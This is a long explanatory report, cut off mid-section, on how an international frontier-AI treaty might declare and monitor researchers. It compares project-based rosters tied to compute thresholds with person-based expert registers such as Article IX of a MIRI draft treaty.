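# Project-based and person-based coverage of frontier AI personnel in treaties

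## What would it mean for an AI treaty to cover a person?

An international agreement on frontier AI would bind states to common rules for developing the most capable general-purpose AI models. Research on verifying such an agreement mostly starts with hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Some proposals also cover the people who develop the models. A state would have to declare certain researchers and engineers to an inspecting body, and those people would have duties such as sitting for interviews or giving notice when they change jobs.

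A covered person is anyone whom an agreement requires a state to declare in this way. Drafters can use two kinds of rule to decide who is covered. Project-based coverage applies to people because they work on a declared training project, meaning an AI development effort that its developer has reported, usually because its computing exceeds a set threshold. Person-based coverage applies to people because of their expertise or career history, whoever employs them. No AI treaty in force contains either rule, so the case for each rests on proposals and on experience in other fields.

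### What states would agree to, and how they would check it

States might adopt rules that range from mild to severe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists public disclosure of every frontier model and regular tests for dangers to international security among the milder options. The most severe option it lists is a halt on any model that poses unmanageable risks.

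*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, contains a full draft treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until developers can do so safely. It would ban training runs above a certain amount of computation and put smaller ones under monitoring. It would also restrict research, including work on better training methods for general-purpose systems, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run across scattered sites where inspectors would not see it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

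Checking would normally begin with a declaration, a report that the inspected party makes about itself. Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security: the prover tries to show that it complies, and the verifier checks whether it does. In a treaty, the prover is a state, which answers for the companies on its territory, and the verifier is another state or an international body. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements give a state both roles, so it demonstrates its own compliance while checking everyone else's.

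The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a possible form of declaration in which a developer would notify its government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the computing power would then confirm the notice before granting access to the chips. From this the verifier would learn that a project exists and which organisation runs it, but not who works on it. A treaty that covered people would have to require that information separately.

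Declaring staff is a form of what Harack and colleagues call cooperative verification, which needs the inspected state's active help, unlike unilateral methods such as satellite imagery and espionage. An intelligence service can keep a list of a rival's leading AI researchers without a treaty. A treaty can add a duty for the rival to supply the names and for the people named to answer questions.

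### Why a verifier would want names as well as chips

Chips are much easier to verify than people. According to the UN board, frontier AI cannot do without chips, large clusters of them are conspicuous, inspectors can measure their capacity, and suppliers can withhold them. TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones. Inspectors cannot measure an engineer's skill, and nobody can take back what she already knows.

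They can, however, be witnesses. A large project is hard to keep secret when hundreds of people have worked on it, and Baker and colleagues rely on this for three of their six layers of verification: whistleblower programmes, interviews of personnel, and national intelligence work. In their whistleblower programme, employees are shown, in confidence, some of the claims their employer has made to the verifier. They also meet the verifier's staff regularly and in person, which makes it harder for a state to silence them. In interviews, the verifier looks for accounts that contradict each other, since interviewees may not want to reveal anything. Witnesses can also expose attempts to defeat the technical checks, since somebody has to tamper with the chip or alter its design.

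The main attraction of this approach is that it needs no new technology, but it is less clear how well it would work. Baker and colleagues concede that a state could involve only a small group of vetted people in a violation and keep them under surveillance, in which case there may be no willing witness.

The other reason to cover people is what they know. AI models improve through better algorithms as well as more computing power, and limits on chips don't restrict algorithms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues rely on a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 27,000 chips today would take about 1,000 in three years, and the current pace may be faster. A verifier that monitored only large clusters would therefore miss a growing share of the danger.

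Much of the research behind such gains also begins with small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these innovations with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster of that size. At this early stage, researchers may therefore be easier to find than the hardware they use. Chips still matter, because ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes hardware that is easier to detect.

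These two reasons for covering people favour different rules. A witness matters for what she has seen on a particular project, so coverage can be tied to that project. Person-based coverage is better suited to know-how, because she keeps it when she changes employers or stops working.

### The four parts of a coverage rule

"Project-based" and "person-based" are rough labels, so it helps to break a rule into its parts. An entry condition starts a person's coverage, and an exit condition ends it. The rule must also specify who reports and what duties follow once someone is listed. In their simplest forms, the two models define these parts as follows.

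| Part of the rule | Project-based coverage | Person-based coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Entry condition | Starting work on a declared training project | Having a specified expertise or career history |
| Exit condition | Leaving the project, or reaching the end of a fixed period afterwards | Passing a review that finds the expertise out of date, or reaching a time limit |
| Who reports | The developer, which keeps a roster of the people on that project | A state or an international body, which keeps a register of experts |
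| Duties | Mainly interviews about the project | Interviews and notice of job changes, whoever the employer is |

Some proposals combine project-based and person-based coverage. Scher uses the term "high-risk researchers" for people who are relatively likely to do consequential restricted research. A researcher may qualify because her permitted work is close to restricted research, or because she has the relevant expertise and resources. Scher expects an agreement to require these researchers, and organisations that pose a similar risk, to declare themselves to the verifier and accept monitoring. The verification measures in the 2025 treaty text similarly cover both researchers who used to work on restricted topics and those now working on closely related ones.

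Two rules can have the same entry condition, which decides whose name goes on a list, and still be very different. Suppose two treaties each cover anyone who joins a declared training project. An engineer joins such a project in January and leaves at the end of June for a small robotics company that has nothing to declare. Under one treaty, her coverage ends on her last day. Her old employer removes her name from the roster, and the verifier has no right to hear about the robotics job. The other treaty adds a five-year post-departure period, during which she must report that job and any later one, and attend an interview if the verifier calls her.

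From January to June, the two treaties look the same from her side. From July onwards, only one verifier knows where she works. If the longer period had no end, the rule would in effect be person-based, because the project would only have been how the verifier learned of her.

### How many people are there to cover?

The number of people a treaty would cover depends on how drafters define who qualifies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues collected estimates for several possible groups, and the largest estimate is roughly a hundred thousand times the smallest.

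| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People whom one executive would trust with very large amounts of computing to develop a frontier model | Under 150 | A 2025 interview with David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research lab |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, scaled up |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | No source given |
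| Employees of the relevant hardware companies | About 1 million | Published headcounts of ten companies |
| People with at least basic technical AI knowledge | Millions to tens of millions | Course enrolments and user numbers of coding and AI websites |

None of these figures comes from a systematic count. Luan's is one person's judgement about whom to trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute". That standard excludes many skilled engineers who could be useful to a covert project, meaning AI development that a state hides from the verifier in breach of an agreement.

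The figure of 5,000 is the best supported, but nearly half of it is an allowance for people nobody has counted. The lists name 470 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 to Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 to Meta's Llama 3, 199 to DeepSeek-V3, 177 to Qwen3 and 168 to Kimi K2, a total of 2,708. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues rounded up generously to account for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough for their contributors to be counted. The lists come from 2024 and 2025, so they leave out anyone these companies have hired since.

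A treaty that relied on rosters would also have to define who "works on" a model, which is not obvious from contributor lists. Baker and colleagues made their own count from published papers and separated core contributors from the rest. GPT-4 had 85 core contributors among 287, Llama 3 had 222 among 529, and Gemini had 712 among 1,254. (Their Llama 3 total is 30 lower than the one above, probably because they left out external collaborators.) The GPT-4 figures appear to exclude the Microsoft staff who supported the training infrastructure, and all three counts probably omit data-centre workers and employees of suppliers. A roster for GPT-4 might therefore have 85 names or well over 287, depending on the definition.

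The estimates for wider groups are weaker. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues give no source for the 70,000 conference attendees, and do not say whether someone who goes to two conferences counts twice. The figure of a million hardware employees is a sum of whole-company headcounts from various dates between 2023 and 2025. More than half of them work for Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones and many other products. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues say there may be only a few thousand crucial hardware researchers. For the broadest group, the evidence includes 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and 4.8 million people who have taken Andrew Ng's introductory machine-learning course, but these figures show interest more than ability.

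In 2026 Scher estimated that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development, with tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. Scher was restating the 2025 estimates, not reporting a new count. The figure is still the most useful one available, as long as readers treat it as an estimate.

It could also be out of date by the time a treaty took effect. Scher limits the claim to a world where humans still drive most AI research, and expects AI systems to be doing much of that research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement comes into force. Baker and colleagues think some people would remain even then, to manage, oversee deployed systems, and build and maintain data centres. They would be a different group from the people on the contributor lists.

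Scher informally guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though the paper calls this speculative. Most of the people in the present counts would then have left the field, at least officially, but would still know how to do the work. They would drop off a roster of current projects but stay on a register of experts unless its exit condition removed them.

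### Where AI treaties stand at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no AI treaty in force requires states to declare personnel. The Council of Europe (2026) describes its framework convention on AI as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention has no system for declaring researchers, and it has not taken effect. According to the law journal eucrim, it needs five ratifications to do so, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union.

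A limit on frontier AI would mean little without the United States and China, and none of the terms reported from their talks so far concerns the people who build AI. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), also reported a planned dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with a round of discussions due in November. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping later agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, though neither side explained how that would work.

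MIRI's treaty is still a proposal by a research group. MIRI's *Summary* presents it as one example of an agreement and expects states to work up to it in stages. They would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each country starts tracking chips and AI research at home. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, which the incident channel agreed in September somewhat resembles. Binding limits on research, and the international checks on researchers that go with them, would come only after the two governments had negotiated verifiable limits on training and tested the methods for checking them.

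## How would coverage through a declared training project work?

Most of the parts needed for project-based coverage already exist. The EU and California use computation thresholds to identify frontier models, and chemical weapons inspectors have a legal right to interview staff at the plants they visit. The roster of project staff would be new, and an agreement would have to settle how a name gets onto it, how the verifier checks it, and when the name comes off.

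### From declaration to departure

Suppose a treaty requires states to declare any training run above 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that make up training. A company planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP can calculate that figure in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data, so the run can be declared before it starts. The figure is also a rough guide to the model's capabilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is the most suitable measure for identifying models that need scrutiny, partly because it correlates with capabilities and risks.

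The company notifies its government, which declares the project to the verifier. The declaration might state the planned computation, the data centres involved and the start date, and name an official responsible for the project.

The company then draws up the roster by role, because duties can vary between roles. An engineer's entry might give her name, employer, job on the project, start date and the systems she can use. The verifier might want regular interviews with the people who write the training code or decide what runs on the chips, but need only the names of technicians who replace faulty servers.

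After that, the roster has to keep up with staff changes. If the company reports only once a quarter, someone could join in the second week and leave in the tenth before the verifier sees her name. A duty to report joiners and leavers within two weeks would close most of that gap. The EU's AI Act already gives companies two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets the Act's compute threshold or they know that it will.

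Between reports, the verifier compares the roster with other records and interviews some of the people listed. When the engineer leaves, the company reports the date, and in the simplest version of the rule, her duties end that day.

### Why a declared project is easier to check

The main argument for this model is that a state can credibly show what a given team does much more easily than it can show that no other team in the country is doing the same work. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can readily open up the sites, processes and people it has declared, but to show that there is no other such team, the evidence would have to rule out everything the state might be hiding. They observe that verification therefore tends to start from declarations, which are limited in number and make concrete claims.

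A roster consists of specific claims, so a verifier knows what evidence would contradict them and where to look for it. For example, if a company reports that 412 people work on a training run and that one of them, Chen, joined on 3 March, a record of Chen starting a training job in February would contradict the reported joining date.

Another advantage of computing power is that it is finite, so the more of a country's chips the declared work accounts for, the fewer remain for anything else. People can't be counted this way, and Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to account for everyone who might know a given fact. But chip accounting can make a roster somewhat more reliable. If the verifier knows which jobs a data centre ran, it can ask who started each large one, and all of those people should be on a roster. This works only for chips the verifier knows about.

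Harack and colleagues make the argument about verification in general, and they are sceptical about monitoring people. A state could hand over extensive details of how it manages its staff while using loyalty tests and threats that the verifier never sees. They suggest that the effort might be better spent on monitoring digital systems. Their work therefore strongly supports starting from declarations but gives much weaker support to adding names.

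### Records that could confirm a roster

A check could start with payroll records, which would reveal employees whom the company had left off its declarations altogether. But these records rarely show which project someone works on, and they omit contractors and staff on loan from a partner company. Access logs are more direct evidence of who works on what, because they record whose badge opened a door, who changed the training code and who used the cluster.

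A fuller record may come from the logs called for in proposals to slow AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every workload on their chips. Its sample log lists the type of work, the user, the chip, the hours used, the model and the data. In one invented row, user "mchen" runs a training script for 96,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). A verifier could look for that person on the roster. Other rows would help less because they list the user as an access key or a team account called "safeguards".

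Dean and Larsen think a basic version of their method would not withstand a company determined to game it. With extra auditing, they believe the error could stay at around 6% even under heavy pressure. That estimate covers only the accounts of computing power, and a roster checked against those accounts would have further errors.

It is also hard to tell which person is responsible for a job that an AI system started. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is performed by AI. As that share grows, more log entries will have no obvious link to a person. A treaty could require a named person to be responsible for every AI agent's account, although someone responsible for hundreds of agents may not know much about what each one did.

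Published author lists can serve as a check on the roster, although they appear only after a model is finished and companies choose whom to credit. A listed author missing from the roster would call for an explanation.

The verifier would learn most from comparing these sources. A remote contractor might appear in neither the payroll nor the badge records, yet have changed the training code forty times. But these records also contain salaries, trade secrets and the movements of key staff, and Harack and colleagues expect military and intelligence bodies in particular to resist disclosing such details. They also note that a check that reveals only compliance may not reduce security at all. To check a roster, the two sides could compare the records on the company's premises, using software both have inspected, and the verifier could take away only the mismatches.

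### Interviews and the chemical weapons precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an interview rule that doesn't require a list of names. Part II of its Verification Annex lets inspectors interview any personnel at the inspected facility to establish relevant facts. Representatives of the inspected state attend and may object to questions they consider irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists on a question, the team puts it to the state in writing. Inspectors can't compel an answer, but they can record a refusal in their report.

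This is close to project-based coverage, except that coverage depends on where a person works. Inspectors can question a chemist because she works at the plant, whatever her qualifications, but this rule gives them no right to seek her out after she leaves. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can likewise interview declared nuclear personnel.

An AI project often has no physical boundary around the people who work on it. The data centre may be in one country and the people who train the model in another, so an inspector who interviewed everyone at the data centre might meet only electricians and security guards. An AI treaty would therefore use the project's roster to determine who is covered, as the convention uses the boundary of the plant.

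Drafters would have more reason to hesitate over letting state representatives sit in on interviews. Their presence may do little harm when an inspector asks what a team does or when a run began, but an engineer who knows of a violation is unlikely to mention it in front of her government. Harack and colleagues doubt that a duty to tell the truth would change this, since a state can involve only people it trusts in a violation. They think interviews could provide fairly high certainty when the stakes are low, but they expect states to reject any robust interview scheme when the stakes are high, for fear of what their staff might accidentally reveal.

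They also describe an alternative in which members of a designated group, all certain to know the relevant facts, travel one at a time to a neutral facility where they can speak freely. A roster would be a natural way to designate the group. The scheme still depends on the state letting them travel. One version would also offer permanent sanctuary to whistleblowers and their families, which would be a lot to ask of a state that considers its AI researchers a strategic asset.

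### Which jobs count?

California law already has a definition that combines computing power with a person's job, though its purpose is to protect whistleblowers. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

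The amount of computation determines which employers are covered, and their employees are covered according to their jobs. Covering people by job resembles a roster, but nobody has to file a list of covered employees, and the status protects them without making them answer to an inspector.

The SB 53 definition is also narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill reduced the number of people eligible. The definition excludes an engineer who writes training code but has no responsibility for safety, although California's general whistleblower law may protect her if she reports illegal conduct. A treaty verifier would want witnesses like her. A treaty that copied the definition would produce a roster of safety staff, who may know less about an unreported training run than the people carrying it out.

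A test based on access would probably work better than one based on job descriptions, which a company could rewrite more easily. The roster could include anyone able to change the training code, start large jobs on the cluster or copy the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Computer systems record these permissions, so the verifier could check them.

Engineers who maintain the cluster or prepare data for many models at once would meet this test for several projects. Their employer could list them on every project's roster, which would create many duplicate entries, or keep one standing roster for shared teams. Leaving them out would be a mistake, since they are well placed to notice a large computing job that nobody can explain.

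### Where a project begins and ends

A final training run comes after months of smaller experiments. Suppose a researcher spends the autumn testing a new way of ordering training data, and her method goes into a run that starts in February, after she has moved to another team. If the project includes only the final run, she never appears on its roster. If it also includes the experiments that led to the run, the company would have had to know in the autumn which experiments would succeed.

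A treaty could avoid the guesswork by covering all of a developer's work to make models more capable. Dean and Larsen suggest how to separate this work from other uses of chips, and in their illustration of a company under no pressure to slow down, it uses 66% of the computing power. Anthropic proposes that companies report how they allocate their computing power. A roster built on this category would include the autumn researcher, but also most of the company's research staff, so limiting coverage to a "project" would no longer exclude many of them. The category would still miss small experiments on chips outside the company's accounts.

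The end of a project is as hard to define as its start. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then refine it in post-training with methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, focused on pretraining but warned that agreements might later need to focus on post-training or on the use of finished models. SB 53 counts both stages toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the developer does after the original run.

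A roster should follow the same boundary. Otherwise, a company could declare a project finished and then have an unlisted team teach the model its most dangerous skills. But many companies keep improving a model after its release, so their projects have no natural end and staff leave the roster only when they change jobs.

A company could also split the earlier example run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations into four runs of 7.5 × 10²⁵, each below a threshold of 10²⁶. The treaty would therefore need to add runs together when one starts from another's weights or trains on its output. Scher and Thiergart discuss a related problem, in which several data centres, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, jointly carry out one large run. Counting the total is again a simple rule, but to apply it the verifier has to know that the sites are working together.

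Scher and Thiergart's answer is "compute accounting". Each data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done, and the verifier tests the registry, for instance by rerunning part of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust. The data centre then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult to achieve against a determined state. Without something like it, a developer could keep people off the roster by the way it labels its runs.

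### Four thresholds compared

The compute threshold for declaring a project matters at least as much as the definition of a project. The thresholds in current law and in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted span four orders of magnitude. The last column below converts them into hardware, assuming that an Nvidia H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed.

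| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it comes from | What happens above it | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Developers need approval and accept monitoring | About 3 |
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | The treaty bans the run | About 320 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Developers notify the Commission and manage systemic risks | About 3,200 |
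| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | Developers owe transparency and whistleblower duties | About 32,000 |

The draft treaty's limits are far stricter than those in the two laws. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would forbid training either model again. They chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

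Under a ban at that level, lawful projects would exist only below 10²⁴. A purely project-based roster would then list people at universities and small companies who train modest models, and the people who built the frontier models would drop off. Project-based coverage therefore suits an agreement that permits supervised frontier training much better than one that stops it.

As the industry grows, the EU's threshold would cover more of it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Many would probably come from the same developers, so roster entries would far outnumber people.

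### What a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed in 2026

An agreement aimed only at the frontier could miss some frontier models if it used California's figure. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, a clarification on Twitter established that these operation counts include post-training.

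Under a treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶, then, most of the year's Claude models would not have triggered a roster. The treaty would miss fewer people than this suggests. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, argues that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. If one of them did, its roster would include many people who also worked on the smaller models. A researcher who worked only on models below the threshold would still be missing, even if one of those models was among the best in the world when it came out.

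SB 53 partly avoids this problem because its whistleblower protection depends on the employer. Once a company has begun training one model above 10²⁶ operations, its covered employees have that protection whichever model they work on. A treaty could likewise require a roster for all of a developer's large projects once one of them crosses the threshold. A company that kept every model just below the threshold would still not have to provide a roster.

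Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations would cover more teams, but only temporarily. If algorithms keep improving at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues rely on, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years and 10²⁴ in a little over four. To keep pace, the threshold would have to fall by two-thirds every year. Each cut would bring in smaller developers, many of whose work is no longer near the frontier.

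A treaty could instead base coverage on a measure of the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. A model trained efficiently on few chips would still reach a low loss, so its developers could not avoid a roster by using less computation. But Kaplan, who welcomes the proposal and has published Anthropic's own figures in response, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A team could use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at science or programming without changing its pretraining loss, so the improvement would not trigger a requirement to declare the team's members.

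## How would coverage that follows a person's expertise work?

Rosters leave out researchers who have only worked on models below the compute threshold and those who left the field before rosters existed. Person-based coverage would include both groups, because it depends on what people know. Drafters would have to define relevant expertise, and somebody would have to find the people who have it.

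Article IX of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the fullest treaty text on the subject. It sets out how states would check that nobody is doing banned AI research.

### Article IX of the draft treaty

Each state would create or appoint a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to restricted research, explain the restrictions to them and penalise violations. The agency would also run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, such as a much cheaper way to train models. A Research Controls division within the treaty's technical body would handle the international checks.

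The division could interview researchers who have "previously worked" on restricted topics and researchers now working in adjacent areas, and it could monitor their employment. It could also place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as companies that used to do AI research. The article introduces these measures with "could include", so the treaty would allow them without guaranteeing any of them. The article also does not mention a register, although nobody could follow the jobs of thousands of people without one.

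Suppose a researcher spent three years improving pretraining methods at a frontier company and, when the treaty takes effect, moves to a firm that makes software for reading medical scans. Her new work is lawful and the firm has no project to declare, but her past work still makes her a covered person. The division would learn of the new job, probably from the domestic agency, and an interviewer might ask what she does there and whether anyone has tried to recruit her for something else. The division would also want to know about any later move. Article IX has no exit condition, so her coverage could last for the rest of her career.

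The set of covered people would also change with the definition of restricted research, which the Research Controls division can revise. Scher and colleagues want to be able to add other approaches to AI, such as brain-inspired designs, if they start to look like a route to superintelligence. Anyone who had worked on such an approach would then count as having "previously worked" on a restricted topic, even though nobody considered it sensitive at the time.

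Read literally, Article IX would already cover a great many semiconductor engineers, because restricted research includes work on AI chips. In their commentary, though, Scher and colleagues treat covering these engineers as optional, for states willing to pay for it. They suggest that monitoring the companies would be cheaper, since chipmaking depends on so many specialised suppliers that a small rogue group would struggle to build its own factory. That is a sensible argument for leaving the engineers out, but the treaty text would have to exclude them explicitly.

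Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for employment monitoring. The centre dates from 1994 and aimed to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs and in contact with scientists abroad. The precedent is only partial, because the centre's help gave scientists who might otherwise have been out of work a reason to come forward, while Article IX has penalties but no comparable offer. Scher and colleagues do say in their commentary that incentives could complement the penalties.

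### Two versions of the same article

Another version of the text, *Article IX*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. *Article IX* covers the same researchers as the November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues but treats them differently.

| | Book website | November 2025 paper |
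|---|---|---|
| Who conducts interviews | ISIA, the treaty's own agency | The United States and China, coordinated by the Research Controls division |
| Role of the researcher's home state | None stated | May oversee the interview "to ensure no misconduct" |
| What the verifier monitors | Employment status and whereabouts | Employment status |
| Who supplies the auditors | ISIA | The United States and China |

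Dropping "whereabouts" makes a large difference to the people covered. Someone might change employers a few times in a decade, but her location changes every day, and a duty to monitor it could mean anything from an annual address form to tracking her phone. States would also have objections, since even the home or work address of a person in an important role may be sensitive for national security, as Harack and colleagues point out.

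The verifier would also lose some information. Employment records won't show that a researcher officially employed by a university has spent six months near a remote military base. A narrower duty, such as reporting any absence of more than a few weeks from the declared workplace, might recover some of that information without continuous tracking.

The changes to interviews are linked. When an international agency asks the questions, a state can at least hope the interviewer is neutral. Under the paper's version, a Chinese researcher might be interviewed by an American official, who could use the meeting to recruit her or to learn about her employer's methods. China would therefore want a representative in the room, as would the United States if the positions were reversed. With that representative present, the researcher would be less candid, as happens with witnesses in chemical weapons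 inspections.

States have a further reason to be cautious about whom they list. Under Article IX, the division is to keep sensitive information as confidential as possible. But under Article X, the technical body passes everything it receives, including registers, to the American and Chinese verification teams, which build on the two countries' intelligence services. If either country registered all its best AI researchers, the list would therefore reach the other's intelligence services.

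### "High-risk researchers"

The category of "high-risk researchers" in Scher's 2026 paper is based on what someone might do rather than what she has done. Because it depends on a person's resources as well as her expertise, it could exclude many people whom Article IX would cover. For example, a retired engineer who once led a frontier training run has "previously worked" on a restricted topic, but she may pose little risk if she has no access to chips.

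Covering people who are likely to do banned research better captures those a verifier should worry about, but it is harder to apply. Employment at a company in 2025 is a matter of record, whereas someone's likelihood of doing banned research in 2029 is a judgement on which rival governments would probably disagree. Scher gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of high-risk organisations but gives no comparable example of an individual.

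The duties in Scher's paper also go well beyond interviews. High-risk researchers might have to register their research plans in advance, submit results for review before publishing them, and use work devices with monitoring software that inspectors oversee. If states feared that researchers would evade the software, they could require them to work in secured rooms without personal devices. Scher also considers lie detectors. He notes that scientists have not established polygraphs as a reliable screening tool, but thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

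Employment monitoring is not one of the 28 mechanisms in the paper's catalogue. The closest mechanism is intelligence gathering on known high-risk people and organisations, which might include searching financial records for signs of hiring or chip rental. For finding covert projects, Scher gives this a higher priority than interviews, and whistleblowers a higher priority than both. A government can gather this intelligence without the other side's consent, so a treaty register would mainly help its intelligence service identify whom to watch.

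The heavier the duties, the narrower the entry condition needs to be. A half-hour interview once a year is tolerable for someone who turns out to be irrelevant, but monitoring her laptop and reviewing her papers before publication is not. A state that accepted interviews for thousands of people might accept the heavier measures for only a few hundred.

Researchers disagree about whether even interviews would work. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged interviews and whistleblower programmes "likely to be effective" and useful for checking many kinds of claim, including those about development practices and chip production. They also had a practical reason to favour these methods, since most of the others they reviewed need years of research first. Harack and colleagues doubt that interviews can work when the stakes are high. They disagree partly because Scher and Thiergart assume that governments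 are strongly committed to cooperating, while Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that AI is bound up with military and intelligence secrets. A state might well be committed to an agreement and still have such secrets, so Scher and Thiergart's optimism probably applies best to researchers with no connection to defence work.

### Who counts as an expert?

The terms "adjacent areas" and "high-risk" are too vague for an official to determine who is covered. A workable rule needs a criterion that different officials would apply in the same way. Drafters could base it on career history, publications, current job or assessed skill, but each of these would include some people it shouldn't and miss others it should include.

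| Entry condition | Example | Whom it wrongly includes | Whom it wrongly misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career history | Worked on pretraining for a frontier model since 2023 | People with a minor part, or whose knowledge is out of date | New graduates, the self-taught, and staff of projects that left no records |
| Publications | Wrote papers on listed topics | Theorists and students who could not run a large project | Engineers who don't publish, and staff of secretive companies |
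| Job role | Now holds a research post at an AI developer | New hires and managers with little technical knowledge | People between jobs, and anyone with a misleading job title |
| Assessed skill | Passes a technical assessment | Capable people who work on something harmless | Anyone who avoids the assessment or fails it on purpose |

Publications are the easiest test to apply, because the evidence is public and an official in one country can check names from another. Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already analyses scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. But a broad test would include far too many people. A register of everyone at the top AI conferences would list about 70,000 people, on the estimate given earlier. Even if it included all 5,000 technical staff of the leading companies, 93% of the entries would be for other people. A narrow test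 would miss the staff of companies that keep their methods secret. It would also become less useful once a ban began, because people doing banned research would have good reason not to publish.

A test based on a person's present job is easy to update but, like a roster, stops covering people when they leave the job. A state could also evade it by moving an entire pretraining team to a ministry and calling them data analysts.

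Assessing skill directly would measure what the verifier cares about, but the people assessed would gain nothing by doing well. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for granting asylum to experts, offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists who had "expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other high technology fields" or were working on defence projects in those fields. Applicants had every reason to prove their expertise because they wanted the visa, whereas a register that brings interviews and monitoring gives people a reason to hide it. Assessors could rely on colleagues' opinions instead, but colleagues might protect a friend or act on a grudge.

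Career history is the most promising basis for a treaty rule. Officials can check it against documents, and people can't change it by deliberately failing a test. The rule would still miss new talent, including what Scher calls rogue academics, who may be ideologically motivated and might make progress through an entirely new approach. To cover them, a treaty could let the verifier propose names, with reasons, for a state to accept or contest. These additions would have to stay few, or the register would depend on the judgements that a career-history rule is meant to avoid.

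### The records behind a career history

A career-history test requires evidence of who worked on what, and most past projects have no official record of that. If a treaty took effect in 2029 and covered everyone who had worked on pretraining for a frontier model since 2023, the verifier could start from published contributor lists for some models. If a company names few or none of its staff, the verifier would have to ask the company, the state or the researchers.

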